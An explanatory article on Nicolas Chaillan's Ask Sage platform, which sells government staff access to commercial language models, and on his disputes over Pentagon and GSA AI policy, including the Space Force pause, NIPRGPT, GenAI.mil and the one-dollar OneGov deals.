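# Nicolas Chaillan, Ask Sage and the case for generative AI in the US government

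## Who is Nicolas Chaillan, and what did he build at Ask Sage?

Nicolas Chaillan is a software entrepreneur who became the first chief software officer of the US Air Force. He later founded Ask Sage, in 2023, to sell US government staff access to commercial artificial intelligence. He sold the company just under three years later for $250 million. During those years he often and bluntly criticized how the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) handled the same technology. Readers should weigh his claims knowing that he had a product in that market.

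Chaillan grew up in France. In an interview for The Pair Program's *How We Hatched* (2025), a podcast about founders, he said he began programming at seven and started his first company at 15. He moved to the United States around 2010 and, a month after becoming a citizen, joined the Department of Homeland Security as chief architect. About 18 months later he went to the Pentagon as an adviser on DevSecOps, a way of making software in which teams release small updates often and build security checks into every step. He then took the Air Force post, which also covered the Space Force, and helped create Cloud One and Platform One, two shared services for military software teams. CyberScoop gives the same outline of his government years, but the account of his youth comes only from him. He resigned in 2021 with a public warning about China.

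Ask Sage dates from January 2023, some weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and writes text or code. Such a tool could help government staff, who spend much of their day summarizing regulations and drafting contracts. But they could not paste government data into a public chatbot, because the provider might store the text or train its next model on it, and a model trained on an agency's files could later reveal them to an outsider who prompted it well. The risk also exists inside an agency, according to German (2026) in the Fortune article *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. An intelligence analyst who works on Iraq should not see secret reports on Chinese weapons, but an assistant trained on all of the agency's files could reveal them to that analyst.

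Much of the data at issue is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but which the government may not freely release. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Controlled Unclassified Information CUI QRC* (2024), a reference sheet for university researchers, lists examples such as Social Security numbers, documents about the energy grid and projects that fall under export rules.

Chaillan built Ask Sage as a model-agnostic platform, software that lets users work with language models from several other companies and switch among them. He told The Pair Program that nobody knew which AI company would win, so he wanted customers to load their data once and use it with any model. He said his team had added one new OpenAI model within three hours of its release.

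### One question, from upload to answer

Suppose an Army maintenance officer has a folder of helicopter manuals that count as CUI and wants to know how to replace a part.

The officer signs in with a common access card, the military's identity card with a chip, and creates a "dataset", which works like a folder labeled either Unclassified or CUI. According to Ask Sage's guide to data management, only people who sign in with a government card can apply the CUI label themselves; others have to ask the company for permission. At first only the officer can see the dataset, but the officer can share it with colleagues in the same organization. Chaillan has described a finer control, in which labels attach to single cells of data and the software checks them against what each user needs to know.

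Next the platform breaks the manuals' text into tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. Ask Sage's *Frequently Asked Questions* says a token is about 3.7 characters of English. The software then turns the text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when passages have similar meanings, and stores these in a searchable database. The company says that it keeps the database for CUI in a part of Microsoft's cloud reserved for government, and that it does not keep the original files. The platform must still keep the manuals' wording in some form, because it can later show the officer the exact passages behind an answer.

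When the officer types the question, the platform converts it into an embedding as well, finds the stored passages closest to it in meaning, and sends the best three to six to a language model with the question. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets the model use the documents without being trained on them, so the same library works with every model the platform offers. Confusingly, the company charges for uploads in "training tokens", although uploading a manual doesn't train a model. It charges for questions and answers in "inference tokens".

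The quality of an answer depends on the documents in the library. Ask Sage warns customers not to mix tank manuals with aircraft manuals, because a tank and a plane may share a model number. The Army had a similar problem. In AFCEA's *U.S. Army Launches Generative AI Platform in Groundbreaking Move*, Army chief information officer Leonel Garciga recalled that an aviation safety project had started with openly available data, much of it from NASA. That data had little to do with an Apache helicopter, and the Army had to start again with military records.

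The officer can choose a model or let the platform choose automatically. Ask Sage's onboarding guide (2026) lists more than 25 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. Sapphire Ventures, the company's lead investor, had advertised more than 150 in *Bringing GenAI to the Federal Government & DoD* (2024). An asterisk marks the models fit for CUI. Providers of the others may train on what users type, so the platform blocks those models once someone attaches a CUI dataset. It also blocks web search, because it cannot control what a search engine records.

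The model then writes its answer, and the officer can open a panel that shows which passages went into it. This check matters because, according to the onboarding guide, the default settings do not prevent stray material from getting into an answer, where it looks just like a correct result until somebody checks. The guide tells users to treat any output as a junior analyst's first draft. Chaillan described a more automatic process in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion*, in which several models check one another's answers and conventional code checks them again. In the guide, comparing models is an optional step that the user starts and that uses tokens.

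Ask Sage calls the last part of the process "fire and forget". It says the model's provider doesn't keep the question or the passages after returning the answer, and never trains on them. Sapphire Ventures called this "zero data retention", which is too broad because the Ask Sage platform itself stores chat histories, settings and datasets, according to the onboarding guide.

### Security approvals

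FedRAMP is the US government's common security approval for cloud services. Its strictest level, FedRAMP High, is for systems where a breach could do "severe or catastrophic" harm, in the words of the software reseller Carahsoft. The Pentagon also has its own scale, the Impact Levels (IL), for the data that a cloud service may hold. IL5 covers CUI that needs more protection than usual, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances secure AI capabilities with IL5 approval for VIA's eJARVIS*, and IL6 covers information classified up to Secret.

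Official pages support most of what Ask Sage has claimed here. The government's FedRAMP listing, *Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory*, includes Ask Sage among the certified services that the physics laboratory uses. Tradewind AI, the Pentagon AI office's marketplace for AI products, records that the Army's chief information officer authorized the platform at IL5 and IL6 inside the Army's cloud. The public evidence for Top Secret authorization is thinner. The claim appears in a press release by Ask Sage (2025) and in trade coverage such as GovCon Wire's *BigBear.ai Completes Ask Sage Acquisition*, though the government may not want to publish such an approval.

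Ask Sage made some of its announcements early. In September 2024 it said it was the only generative AI platform with authority to operate at both FedRAMP High and IL5. But an undated DoD Cyber Exchange list of approved cloud services, apparently from about that time, has Ask Sage at IL5 for testing only, with the remark "Not Authorized for Operational Use". Ask Sage says its Pentagon-wide IL5 authorization came in October 2024, and Roberts reports in *Ask Sage AI Platform Achieves FedRAMP High Authorization* that the company announced its FedRAMP High authorization only in 2025. A single agency can approve a product for its own use before the central offices do, so the September claim may have been true in a narrow sense, though most readers would have taken it more broadly.

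### Contracts and customers

Ask Sage owes its success to the Army's business. The Army began using the platform in September 2024 with 400 accounts on its own cloud, according to DefenseScoop's *Army implements generative AI platform to cArmy cloud environment* (2024). In December 2024, Sapphire Ventures led an Ask Sage funding round that raised $17 million according to Founder Lodge (2024), a startup funding database.

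In May 2025 the Army opened the platform to its whole workforce as the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace. The Army used the Workspace to write its announcement, *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025). The contract allowed the Army to order up to $49 million over five years, but did not guarantee the company anything close to that amount. Users got 30 days free. After that their organizations had to buy tokens, which caused trouble when the Army's tokens ran short.

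A month later, the Pentagon's AI office and the Army added $10 million for one year. This extended access to the Joint Staff, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the combatant commands, the 11 headquarters that run US military operations around the world. Garciga said the Workspace had gone from almost no users to about 19,000 in less than 45 days. Breaking Defense noted that the free trial may explain some of that growth. The total was also well short of the 150,000 Army users Chaillan had spoken of in April. Ask Sage gained civilian customers as well. In August 2025, Argonne National Laboratory, a Department of Energy research center, adopted the platform across the laboratory, according to Ask Sage (2025). Still, about 65% of the company's business was with the Pentagon, according to German in Fortune.

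It is harder to establish how many people used Ask Sage. The company preferred to count "teams", and the reported numbers changed oddly. BigBear.ai, the contractor that bought Ask Sage, gave the highest number, which Washington Technology reported in *BigBear pushes into agentic AI arena with $250M acquisition*.

| Date | Published by | Government teams | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Ask Sage | over 14,000 | not given |
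| October 2024 | Ask Sage | over 14,000 | 30,000 in the Pentagon |
| December 2024 | Sapphire Ventures | over 14,000 | over 70,000 in the Pentagon |
| June 2025 | Ask Sage | over 15,000 | not given |
| November 2025 | Washington Technology | 16,000 | 100,000 |
| April 2026 | German | 14,000 | not given |

Every figure seems to come from the company, its investor or its buyer, and none came with a definition of a team. The October 2024 figures work out to about two Pentagon users per team, which suggests that many "teams" were one or two people with an account. The number of Pentagon users then more than doubled in two months, while the number of teams did not change. The 14,000 in Fortune could mean that customers had left, and Chaillan did tell the magazine that new government subscriptions had leveled off since January, but it could just as well be an old number.

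### Thirty-five times faster?

Chaillan told AFCEA's magazine that developers who use Ask Sage write code 35 times faster, and that acquisition staff finish 50 tasks in the time one used to take. In press releases, the company later promised contractors a gain in "velocity" of up to 35 times. On the podcast, Chaillan said one person turns into 35 people. He offered his own firm as evidence, saying that he and his wife had built Ask Sage largely by themselves and that it had written about 90% of its own code.

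That is an anecdote about an experienced programmer working on his own software. Chaillan has not explained which tasks he timed, who performed them or what he compared them with, and there appears to be no independent measurement of the platform. In the post announcing its investment, his lead investor said skilled workers report gains of around 40% from AI, whereas a factor of 35 would be a gain of 3,400%.

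In the one case for which the Army has given figures, an official said that staff had used the Workspace to update 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week. The Army estimated that people would have needed 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years, at ten minutes per description. The 5.7 years assumes round-the-clock work; at 2,000 working hours a year, it would be 25 years. The 300,000 deserves some weight because it is the customer's own count. The estimate of hours saved depends on the assumed ten minutes, and the Army did not report how many of the new descriptions were wrong or how long people spent checking them. Ask Sage soon listed the 50,000 hours among its accomplishments, along with a claimed 95% saving in time and cost on security paperwork, and gave no method for either figure.

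### The sale, and what came after

BigBear.ai, a Virginia contractor that sells AI to defense and border agencies, announced on 10 November 2025 that it would buy Ask Sage for $250 million. Ask Sage expected about $25 million in annual recurring revenue for 2025, roughly six times the 2024 figure, according to Intelligence Community News' *BigBear.ai to acquire Ask Sage*. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of a company's subscriptions, which is not a standard accounting measure and is not the same as audited sales.

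The price was ten times that revenue, and some thought it a bad deal. Hunterbrook's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* noted that the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its own free portal to commercial models, 29 days after the announcement. A Hunterbrook affiliate was betting that BigBear.ai's shares would fall, but the dates are right. Intelligence Community News' *BigBear.ai closes Ask Sage acquisition* reported that the deal closed on 31 December for $250 million in cash. Nearly 30 employees moved to BigBear.ai, according to Janney's *BigBear.ai completes $250M Ask Sage purchase* (2026), so the price was more than $8 million per employee.

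Chaillan joined BigBear.ai as chief technology officer and stayed about two months. On 1 March 2026 he announced on LinkedIn that he was stepping down to focus on his family and would remain as an adviser, according to GovCon Wire's *Kevin McAleenan Highlights BigBear.ai's Strong Financial Position in 2025 Financial Report*, though Fortune dates his departure to February. He does not appear to have announced a new public role since, but in April he spoke to Fortune about the market he had left, which he valued at around $2 billion.

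BigBear.ai then retired the Ask Sage brand for Pentagon customers in July 2026 and replaced it with a redesigned platform under its own name, according to ExecutiveBiz's *BigBear.ai Retires Ask Sage Brand, Rolls Out Air-Gapped GenAI for DOW*. The new version includes a device that runs models without connecting to any outside network, for work up to the most closely held Top Secret material. Agencies that already buy models elsewhere can license the platform without buying BigBear.ai's tokens. Other customers could still find the old name in August 2026 in AWS Marketplace's *Cloud Compute and Storage for Enterprise GenAI Platform*, which listed Ask Sage as the seller and again gave the number of government teams as 16,000.

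## Why did he oppose the military's limits on chatbots and its in-house tools?

Chaillan argued that banning chatbots would push military staff onto unapproved ones, and that the government would waste public money by building its own. Both arguments also suited his business. Ask Sage lost some users to a ban, and it competed with government tools that were free for their users.

### The Space Force pause

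On 29 September 2023 Lisa Costa, the Space Force's chief technology and innovation officer, sent a memo telling the service's members to stop putting government data into web-based generative AI tools unless the service had specifically approved the tool. Costa wrote that the technology would "undoubtedly revolutionize our workforce", but she had concerns about cybersecurity, data handling and procurement rules, according to a Bloomberg report in Stars and Stripes. She did not elaborate on these concerns, and she planned to issue new guidance within 30 days.

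Chaillan called the pause "a very short-sighted decision" and said it had affected at least 500 people who were using Ask Sage. He emailed Costa and other senior officials to warn about China and to argue that the Air Force had already "whitelisted" his service, meaning it had put Ask Sage on a list of permitted software.

Ask Sage's approval was limited. In July 2023, Pentagon spokesperson Tim Gorman told Bloomberg that the military services could authorize it temporarily, for unclassified information that was releasable to the public. The company was still seeking permission to handle controlled information, and says it did not get Pentagon-wide IL5 authorization until October 2024. Chaillan said his customers used the tool to write reports. Some of those reports probably contained material that nobody had cleared for release, the kind of problem Costa was worried about.

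His user numbers are also uncertain. He claimed about 10,000 users across the Pentagon, but a spokesperson could not verify the figure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*. The 500 Guardians had used the platform at some point in the previous six months, so fewer may have been relying on it when the memo came out.

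Chaillan's better argument was that a ban creates more "shadow IT", software that people use for work without their employer's approval. He told the magazine that staff who cannot use a chatbot on government equipment will turn to their personal devices. He said some had already opened personal accounts on Ask Sage, and he told Bloomberg that some paid the $30 monthly fee themselves. This is evidence of demand, but not evidence that the ban drove people to unapproved tools, because he did not say when they had opened the accounts, and neither he nor the Space Force published a count of people who switched to their own devices.

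Air Force leaders also feared that troops might put sensitive data into unauthorized systems, which is partly why they released their own chatbot in 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. But Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force brigadier general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, said in the magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* that once someone has entered information into a system that wasn't designed for it, nobody can simply wipe it clean. A short pause to write rules therefore seems reasonable, but a long one is harder to defend because the temptation to use personal devices grows while people wait.

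It is not clear how long the Space Force's pause lasted, since the service does not appear to have announced an end to it. Guardians got access to the Air Force's chatbot in June 2024, more than eight months after the memo. By December 2024 the service was promoting the technology through a Generative AI Challenge with three finalists (Space Force, 2024). Seth Whitworth, a Space Force official, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Paused AI Adoption in ’23; Now It’s Looking to Automate Ops* that there had been "fear that data would leak". He said the service had since worked with the Air Force and the Pentagon to re-establish guidelines, but gave no date for them. If Guardians had no approved tool until June 2024, Chaillan had good reason to complain about the delay.

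### NIPRGPT

In October 2023 Chaillan told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pause made him wonder whether the military was "thinking of building their own stuff", which he said would mean "massive taxpayers' spending". No Pentagon official had publicly discussed such a plan. Eight months later the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot named after NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network.

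Like Ask Sage, NIPRGPT used RAG to answer questions about users' documents. It was authorized at IL5 and could hold CUI, but the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) barred export-controlled data, health records and personally identifiable information. These rules limited its use for office work such as performance reviews. Whitworth said Guardians found chatbots helpful for writing them, but they would have had to leave out the names.

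The laboratory's officials never presented NIPRGPT as a permanent product. Alexis Bonnell, its chief information officer, called it a "critical bridge" for the period when commercial tools were still going through security checks. In DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*, Amanda Bullock, the laboratory's AI lead, hoped that commercial tools would "vastly surpass" it. She said that when users asked for better features, her team told them that a small business already sold what they needed, which was consistent with Chaillan's own view. The Air Force also did not train a language model from scratch. A spokesperson described NIPRGPT as a set of commercial tools that industry had integrated with the laboratory, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*.

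The Air Force does not appear to have published the total cost of NIPRGPT, so it is hard to tell whether it was a massive expense. The laboratory said it came at no additional cost to units or users, which only means that another budget paid for it. About 80,000 people tried the chatbot in its first three months. At the $30 a month that Ask Sage charged some individuals in 2023, subscriptions for all of them would have cost about $29 million a year, and subscriptions for the 700,000 people who had used NIPRGPT by the end would have cost $252 million a year. The Pentagon would surely have negotiated a lower price, and many of those people may have tried the tool only once. Still, NIPRGPT could have cost millions of dollars a year and been cheaper than buying subscriptions. Some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting time and money on it, but Air & Space Forces Magazine did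 not name them, so it is unclear whether Ask Sage was among them.

The Army's decisions gave Chaillan's argument some support. In April 2025 it blocked NIPRGPT from its networks, citing cybersecurity and data governance. Gabriel Chiulli, a technology officer in the Army's cloud agency, said the Army was moving from experiments to real use and wanted guardrails in place first. A month later, the Army opened Ask Sage to its whole workforce. But it had also built its own chatbot, CamoGPT, so it did not oppose in-house tools on principle.

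The Air Force shut NIPRGPT down on 31 December 2025, months earlier than planned. Users had about three weeks to save their work. Their files would not move automatically to the replacement, and the Air Force had not provided an export tool when DefenseScoop reported on the shutdown. People who build their routines around an experimental tool may have to start over at short notice.

### GenAI.mil

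The Pentagon launched the replacement, GenAI.mil, on 9 December 2025. Some employees suspected a cybersecurity test when the invitation popped up on their screens, according to Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then emailed the whole workforce to say he expected them to log in and start using it immediately. Anyone with a common access card and a connection to the unclassified network could use a version of Google's Gemini approved for controlled unclassified information (CUI).

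GenAI.mil is a government portal, but the models in it come from private companies. The Pentagon's AI office signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026). The Pentagon was now dealing directly with companies whose models Ask Sage offered, and it no longer needed Ask Sage as an intermediary for everyday work. So Chaillan's 2023 warning about the military "building their own stuff" applies at most to the portal.

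Use of GenAI.mil grew fast, though the published figures are not fully consistent. Breaking Defense reported 1.1 million unique users in February 2026, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million in early July. In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, repeated the 1.7 million figure and said that about half a million of those users used generative AI nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. The next day, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported the higher weekly figure. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used the site, so Mazol's total was probably out of date. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described the 1.5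 million users reported in June as daily users, which is hard to reconcile with Mazol's half million.

Mazol compared the 1.7 million with the roughly 80,000 people who, he said, were using generative AI in the department when the second Trump administration began. But 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT by the time GenAI.mil replaced it, so a good part of the growth came before the new portal, on the kind of tool that Mazol dismissed as "homebrew".

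None of these numbers measure the quality of the work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that reports to Congress that once took 200 hours of staff time now take five. That is a factor of 40, more than the factor of 35 Chaillan claimed for Ask Sage, and the evidence for it is no better. The Next Web noted that the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates or other measures of quality.

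### Starting again with each model

On 9 February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would add ChatGPT to the portal. Chaillan, then BigBear.ai's chief technology officer, responded on LinkedIn by calling the launch "beyond stupid, wasteful and moronic" and saying the Pentagon's technology chief was "as technical as my dog", according to Hunterbrook. He also argued that staff deserved better than a "tabbed interface" in which they had to "start from scratch every time they switch models".

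Hunterbrook's affiliated fund was betting against BigBear.ai, so the outlet had a reason to quote the angriest lines from Chaillan's posts. No other outlet appears to have reprinted the posts, so it is hard to judge what else he wrote in them.

When he made the complaint, users had nothing to switch to. The portal offered only Gemini until 31 August 2026, when ChatGPT and Grok arrived together, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Breaking Defense had treated xAI's Grok as already available in February, but later accounts contradict this. OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to be there in "early July", according to Konkel and Kelley (2026) in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. ChatGPT first went through months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.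 Chaillan was therefore criticizing a design he expected to see. He could more easily have attacked the portal for offering one company's model for almost nine months, when Ask Sage users could choose from more than 25.

His prediction seems to have been right. The military version of ChatGPT has its own files, projects and custom assistants, and the government version of Grok has its own workspaces and saved "playbooks". The published feature lists include no common library and no way to move a conversation from one model to another. The maintenance officer, who uploads the helicopter manuals to Ask Sage only once, would apparently have to upload them to each product on GenAI.mil separately. The Pentagon's news service promoted the new line-up in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, where Lopez described it as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion", but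 users would have to gather and compare those opinions themselves. Roger Entner, an industry analyst, told ClearanceJobs that having several providers allows a "Council of Models" that makes joint decisions, but the Pentagon has not announced such a feature.

The same difficulty affects the agents that staff have built to carry out tasks in several steps. Personnel used a Gemini tool to make more than 100,000 of them in under five weeks. An official told DefenseScoop that the department was building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock", and with three suppliers it can drop one and keep working. But a unit that has built its routines in Gemini would probably still have to rebuild them elsewhere.

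This is a practical concern, because the Pentagon has already lost a supplier. It had planned to offer Anthropic's Claude too, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. Ask Sage could not have kept Claude available to those users either, but their document libraries would have worked with the remaining models.

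Classified work was a clearer advantage for Ask Sage. GenAI.mil launched for unclassified data only, and in September 2026 Mazol still described its extension to Secret and Top Secret networks as a future step. The Army had already authorized Ask Sage at IL6. For outside information, ChatGPT on GenAI.mil has an "Offline Search" that gives citations and can be refreshed with new material. The announced features do not include direct links to military databases, though the Pentagon has promised to add more features over time.

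How much this matters depends on the job. Michael gave job descriptions, meeting notes and budgets as examples of typical use. Someone who drafts a job description in Gemini and wants to try ChatGPT loses a minute or two. Chaillan's complaint matters more for people who work with hundreds of technical documents. The Pentagon has not reported how many of its users do this.

### Was he defending his sales?

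Chaillan had an obvious commercial interest in opposing these policies. The Space Force pause cut off some of his customers, and GenAI.mil gave away much of what his company sold. *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Wakeman, 2025) reports that in August 2025 he also filed protests against the government's agreements with those two companies. He had helped create shared government services himself, Cloud One and Platform One, and does not seem to have objected to such platforms in general before he had a competing one to sell.

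But he had attacked the Pentagon for adopting AI too slowly when he resigned in 2021, more than a year before Ask Sage existed. By February 2026 BigBear.ai had already bought Ask Sage for cash, so lost sales would have hurt his employer more directly than him, unless he also held BigBear.ai shares. Wounded pride may explain the tone of the posts just as well as money does.

His interest is a reason to check his claims. The published feature lists support his complaint about switching models. His charge of waste has much less support, because he offered no cost comparison and the Pentagon does not appear to have published what the portal costs to run. GenAI.mil is free to its users, but the department still pays for it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that the department lacked enough computing capacity and needed to match the size of its models to the task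 to cut costs. Ask Sage's token charges at least give each unit a reason to economize.

By February 2026, the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps had all adopted the portal as their preferred platform, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*. The Navy had made it mandatory, while the Army said it would not completely cut off its existing AI tools, which included Ask Sage.

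## How does he think the government should buy AI?

Chaillan wants agencies to buy commercial AI products instead of building their own, and to avoid deals that tie them to one model company. He made the first argument in *AI.gov*, a June 2025 commentary for Nextgov. He criticized a project of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, and the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. They planned a chat assistant, a way for agencies' software to use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a console for analyzing how a whole agency used them.

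Chaillan wrote that companies already sold better versions of all of this. In his view, government-built tools tend to have half the features, often cost more than a license, and discourage companies that have spent millions on security approvals in the hope of winning contracts. He said GSA should have worked with vendors to develop specialized agents for jobs such as fraud detection and contract analysis. He gave no cost figures for AI.gov or for any commercial alternative. The features he called "already available" fit Ask Sage well, though the company was named only in the author's note at the end.

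Chaillan also argued that the law was on his side. He wrote that Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchases, explicitly requires agencies to buy commercial products rather than develop their own, and that AI.gov was in "direct violation" of this principle. The preference for commercial products goes back to the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which tells agencies to buy them "to the maximum extent practicable" when they meet the agency's needs. This is less strict than he suggested, because an agency may find that nothing on the market meets its needs. It is also doubtful that a rule about what agencies acquire stops government employees from writing software themselves. GSA also planned to use commercial models, as the Air Force did with NIPRGPT. It was building only the layer between the user and the models, which is what Ask Sage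 sells.

GSA's officials have mostly defended central buying, and their case for it is also the best argument for a central platform. Heather Stier, a GSA adviser, said in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* (2026) that fragmented purchasing raises costs and makes risks hard to manage. For decades, agencies had negotiated separately for the same software and often paid different prices. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing arm, said in Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform* that he wanted to use "the federal wallet as one negotiating leverage point". Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, objected that agencies need different things from the same product, and that an agency can't easily hold a vendor to a contract that GSA wrote. GSA replied that agencies still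 deal directly with vendors for support.

GSA now runs its own platform, USAi. Agencies used it for free until about September 2026, when GSA introduced a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs" (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). GSA did not give Will the amounts, so it is still unknown whether USAi costs more than a commercial platform.

### AI for procurement paperwork

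Chaillan also wants agencies to use AI in the purchasing process. Before a complicated purchase, an agency writes a request for proposals, which tells companies what it needs and how it will choose a winner. Mistakes in these documents can be expensive. Losing bidders protest so often that program managers commonly set aside three months for protests, according to Breaking Defense's *Trust but verif-AI*.

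In 2024 Ask Sage gave the Army a tool for drafting contract documents. Before drafting anything, the software takes the user through a checklist of questions, such as which type of contract fits, what the work includes and how to narrow the field of bidders. One model writes the draft from the answers. A second model then looks for legal risks and for conflicts with the Federal Acquisition Regulation and the Pentagon's supplement to it, and conventional code makes further checks. The user receives the draft and a report on passages that may be unclear. Chaillan said a human always reads the whole document, and the Army said its lawyers would still review every contract.

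The checklist may be the most useful part, since it makes the buyer settle the main decisions before there is any text. The second model is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because language models learn from much of the same material and can miss the same errors. Breaking Defense also pointed out that people often approve a machine's output without reading it carefully. Chaillan claimed, without citing any test, that the software understands procurement rules better than people do, because ten people would give ten different answers.

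The company's marketing goes further: Ask Sage's *From 5 days to 32 minutes* implies a 75-fold speedup if those are eight-hour days. The company promotes the same platform for writing requests, answering them and grading the answers. If the agency and the bidders both use it, a model may grade text that another model wrote, and the agency will have to make sure that the best-written proposal doesn't beat a better offer.

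### The one-dollar deals

Two months after the AI.gov article, GSA began buying commercial AI on a large scale through OneGov, its program for central software purchases. On 6 August 2025 it announced that agencies could get a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. It announced the same price for Claude on 12 August and 47 cents for Google's Gemini on 21 August.

This was closer to what Chaillan had asked for in June, but he objected to it too. On 15 August Ask Sage filed bid protests with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that rules on complaints about federal purchases, against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals. About a week later Chaillan confirmed a third protest, against the Google deal, to Washington Technology, which reported it in *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement*.

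His security complaint was partly right. He told Wakeman that the $1 products were commercial versions without FedRAMP approval, that agencies could not use them for CUI, and that agencies would have to pay the regular fees for the secure models. ChatGPT Enterprise did lack FedRAMP approval until early 2026, when it received approval at the lowest level. But GSA (2025) said that Claude for Government, which was part of the Anthropic deal, supported work at FedRAMP High.

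Chaillan also argued that the government must pay catalog or market prices for commercial products, and that $1 was neither. Rules on fair prices mostly protect the government from paying too much, but he objected to the low price because of vendor lock-in, in which a customer depends on one supplier and switching is difficult. A company can afford to lose money in the first year if the customer cannot easily leave in the second. Chaillan complained that there was "no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five".

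He weakened this argument by saying that agencies could not use the products "in any meaningful way", since agencies won't get locked in to products they can't use. He also complained that GSA had broken its own policy of dealing directly with software makers by making the deals through the reseller Carahsoft. Carahsoft had been selling Ask Sage under the same government contract since September 2024.

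GAO dismissed the OpenAI and Anthropic protests on 18 December 2025 without deciding whether any of these complaints were right. One reason, according to *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), its decision on the OpenAI deal, was that GAO reviews how agencies award contracts but generally not how they manage them afterward. GSA had added ChatGPT to Carahsoft's existing contract in June 2024, and the $1 offer only changed the price list. Ask Sage conceded that it was asking GAO to undo that change.

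There is an exception for a change so large that it goes beyond the original contract, because the agency should then have held a new competition. Ask Sage invoked this exception after GSA asked GAO to dismiss the case. GAO's second reason was that only an "interested party", a company that bid or could bid for the contract, can use it. Ask Sage, a supplier to Carahsoft, replied that it sold in the "same competitive channel" as OpenAI. GAO accepted that the deal might hurt Ask Sage's sales but said that a supplier's losses do not give it the right to protest. GAO's Anthropic decision, also titled *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), has nearly the same wording, but its security complaint is about export controls.

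The ruling left the deals hard to challenge. Carahsoft held the contract and was selling the discounted products, so it had little reason to object, while a competitor that did have a reason could not get a hearing. In Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts*, Chaillan said that the government had used "exploitative loopholes" and that the deals guaranteed "the squandering of billions in taxpayer dollars", though he did not show how he reached that amount.

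The outcome of the Google protest is unclear. It was not yet on GAO's docket when Chaillan confirmed it, and Washington Technology's December article covers only the other two rulings. GSA sold Gemini through Carahsoft as well, so GAO would probably have dismissed that protest for the same reasons.

### After the first year

All three offers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. GSA reached new agreements for ChatGPT and Claude and twice extended the old one for Gemini.

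| Product | First price | Extensions | Latest terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | none | 50% off token use until 31 December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | to 31 October 2026 | 40% off token use |
| Gemini | 47 cents per agency | to 15 November 2026, then to 28 February 2027 | 47 cents per agency |

OpenAI also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user, according to Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. The Claude terms come from Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, and the latest Gemini date comes from Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. Reports differ on the old Claude price. Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, gave it as $1 per user, while reports from 2025 gave it as $1 per agency.

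Chaillan was right that the nominal prices for ChatGPT and Claude would not last, but he was too pessimistic about what would follow. Neither new deal requires agencies to spend a minimum amount, and GSA (2026) promised 27 months of "stable, discounted pricing" for ChatGPT. However, a percentage discount limits what agencies pay only if the list price doesn't rise, and GSA did not announce a cap on list prices.

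No agency appears to have announced switching suppliers when its first deal ended. This fits his prediction of lock-in, but satisfied customers would have stayed too, and Gemini users faced no price increase. A proper test would compare what agencies paid after renewal with what a rival would have charged them, including the cost of moving.

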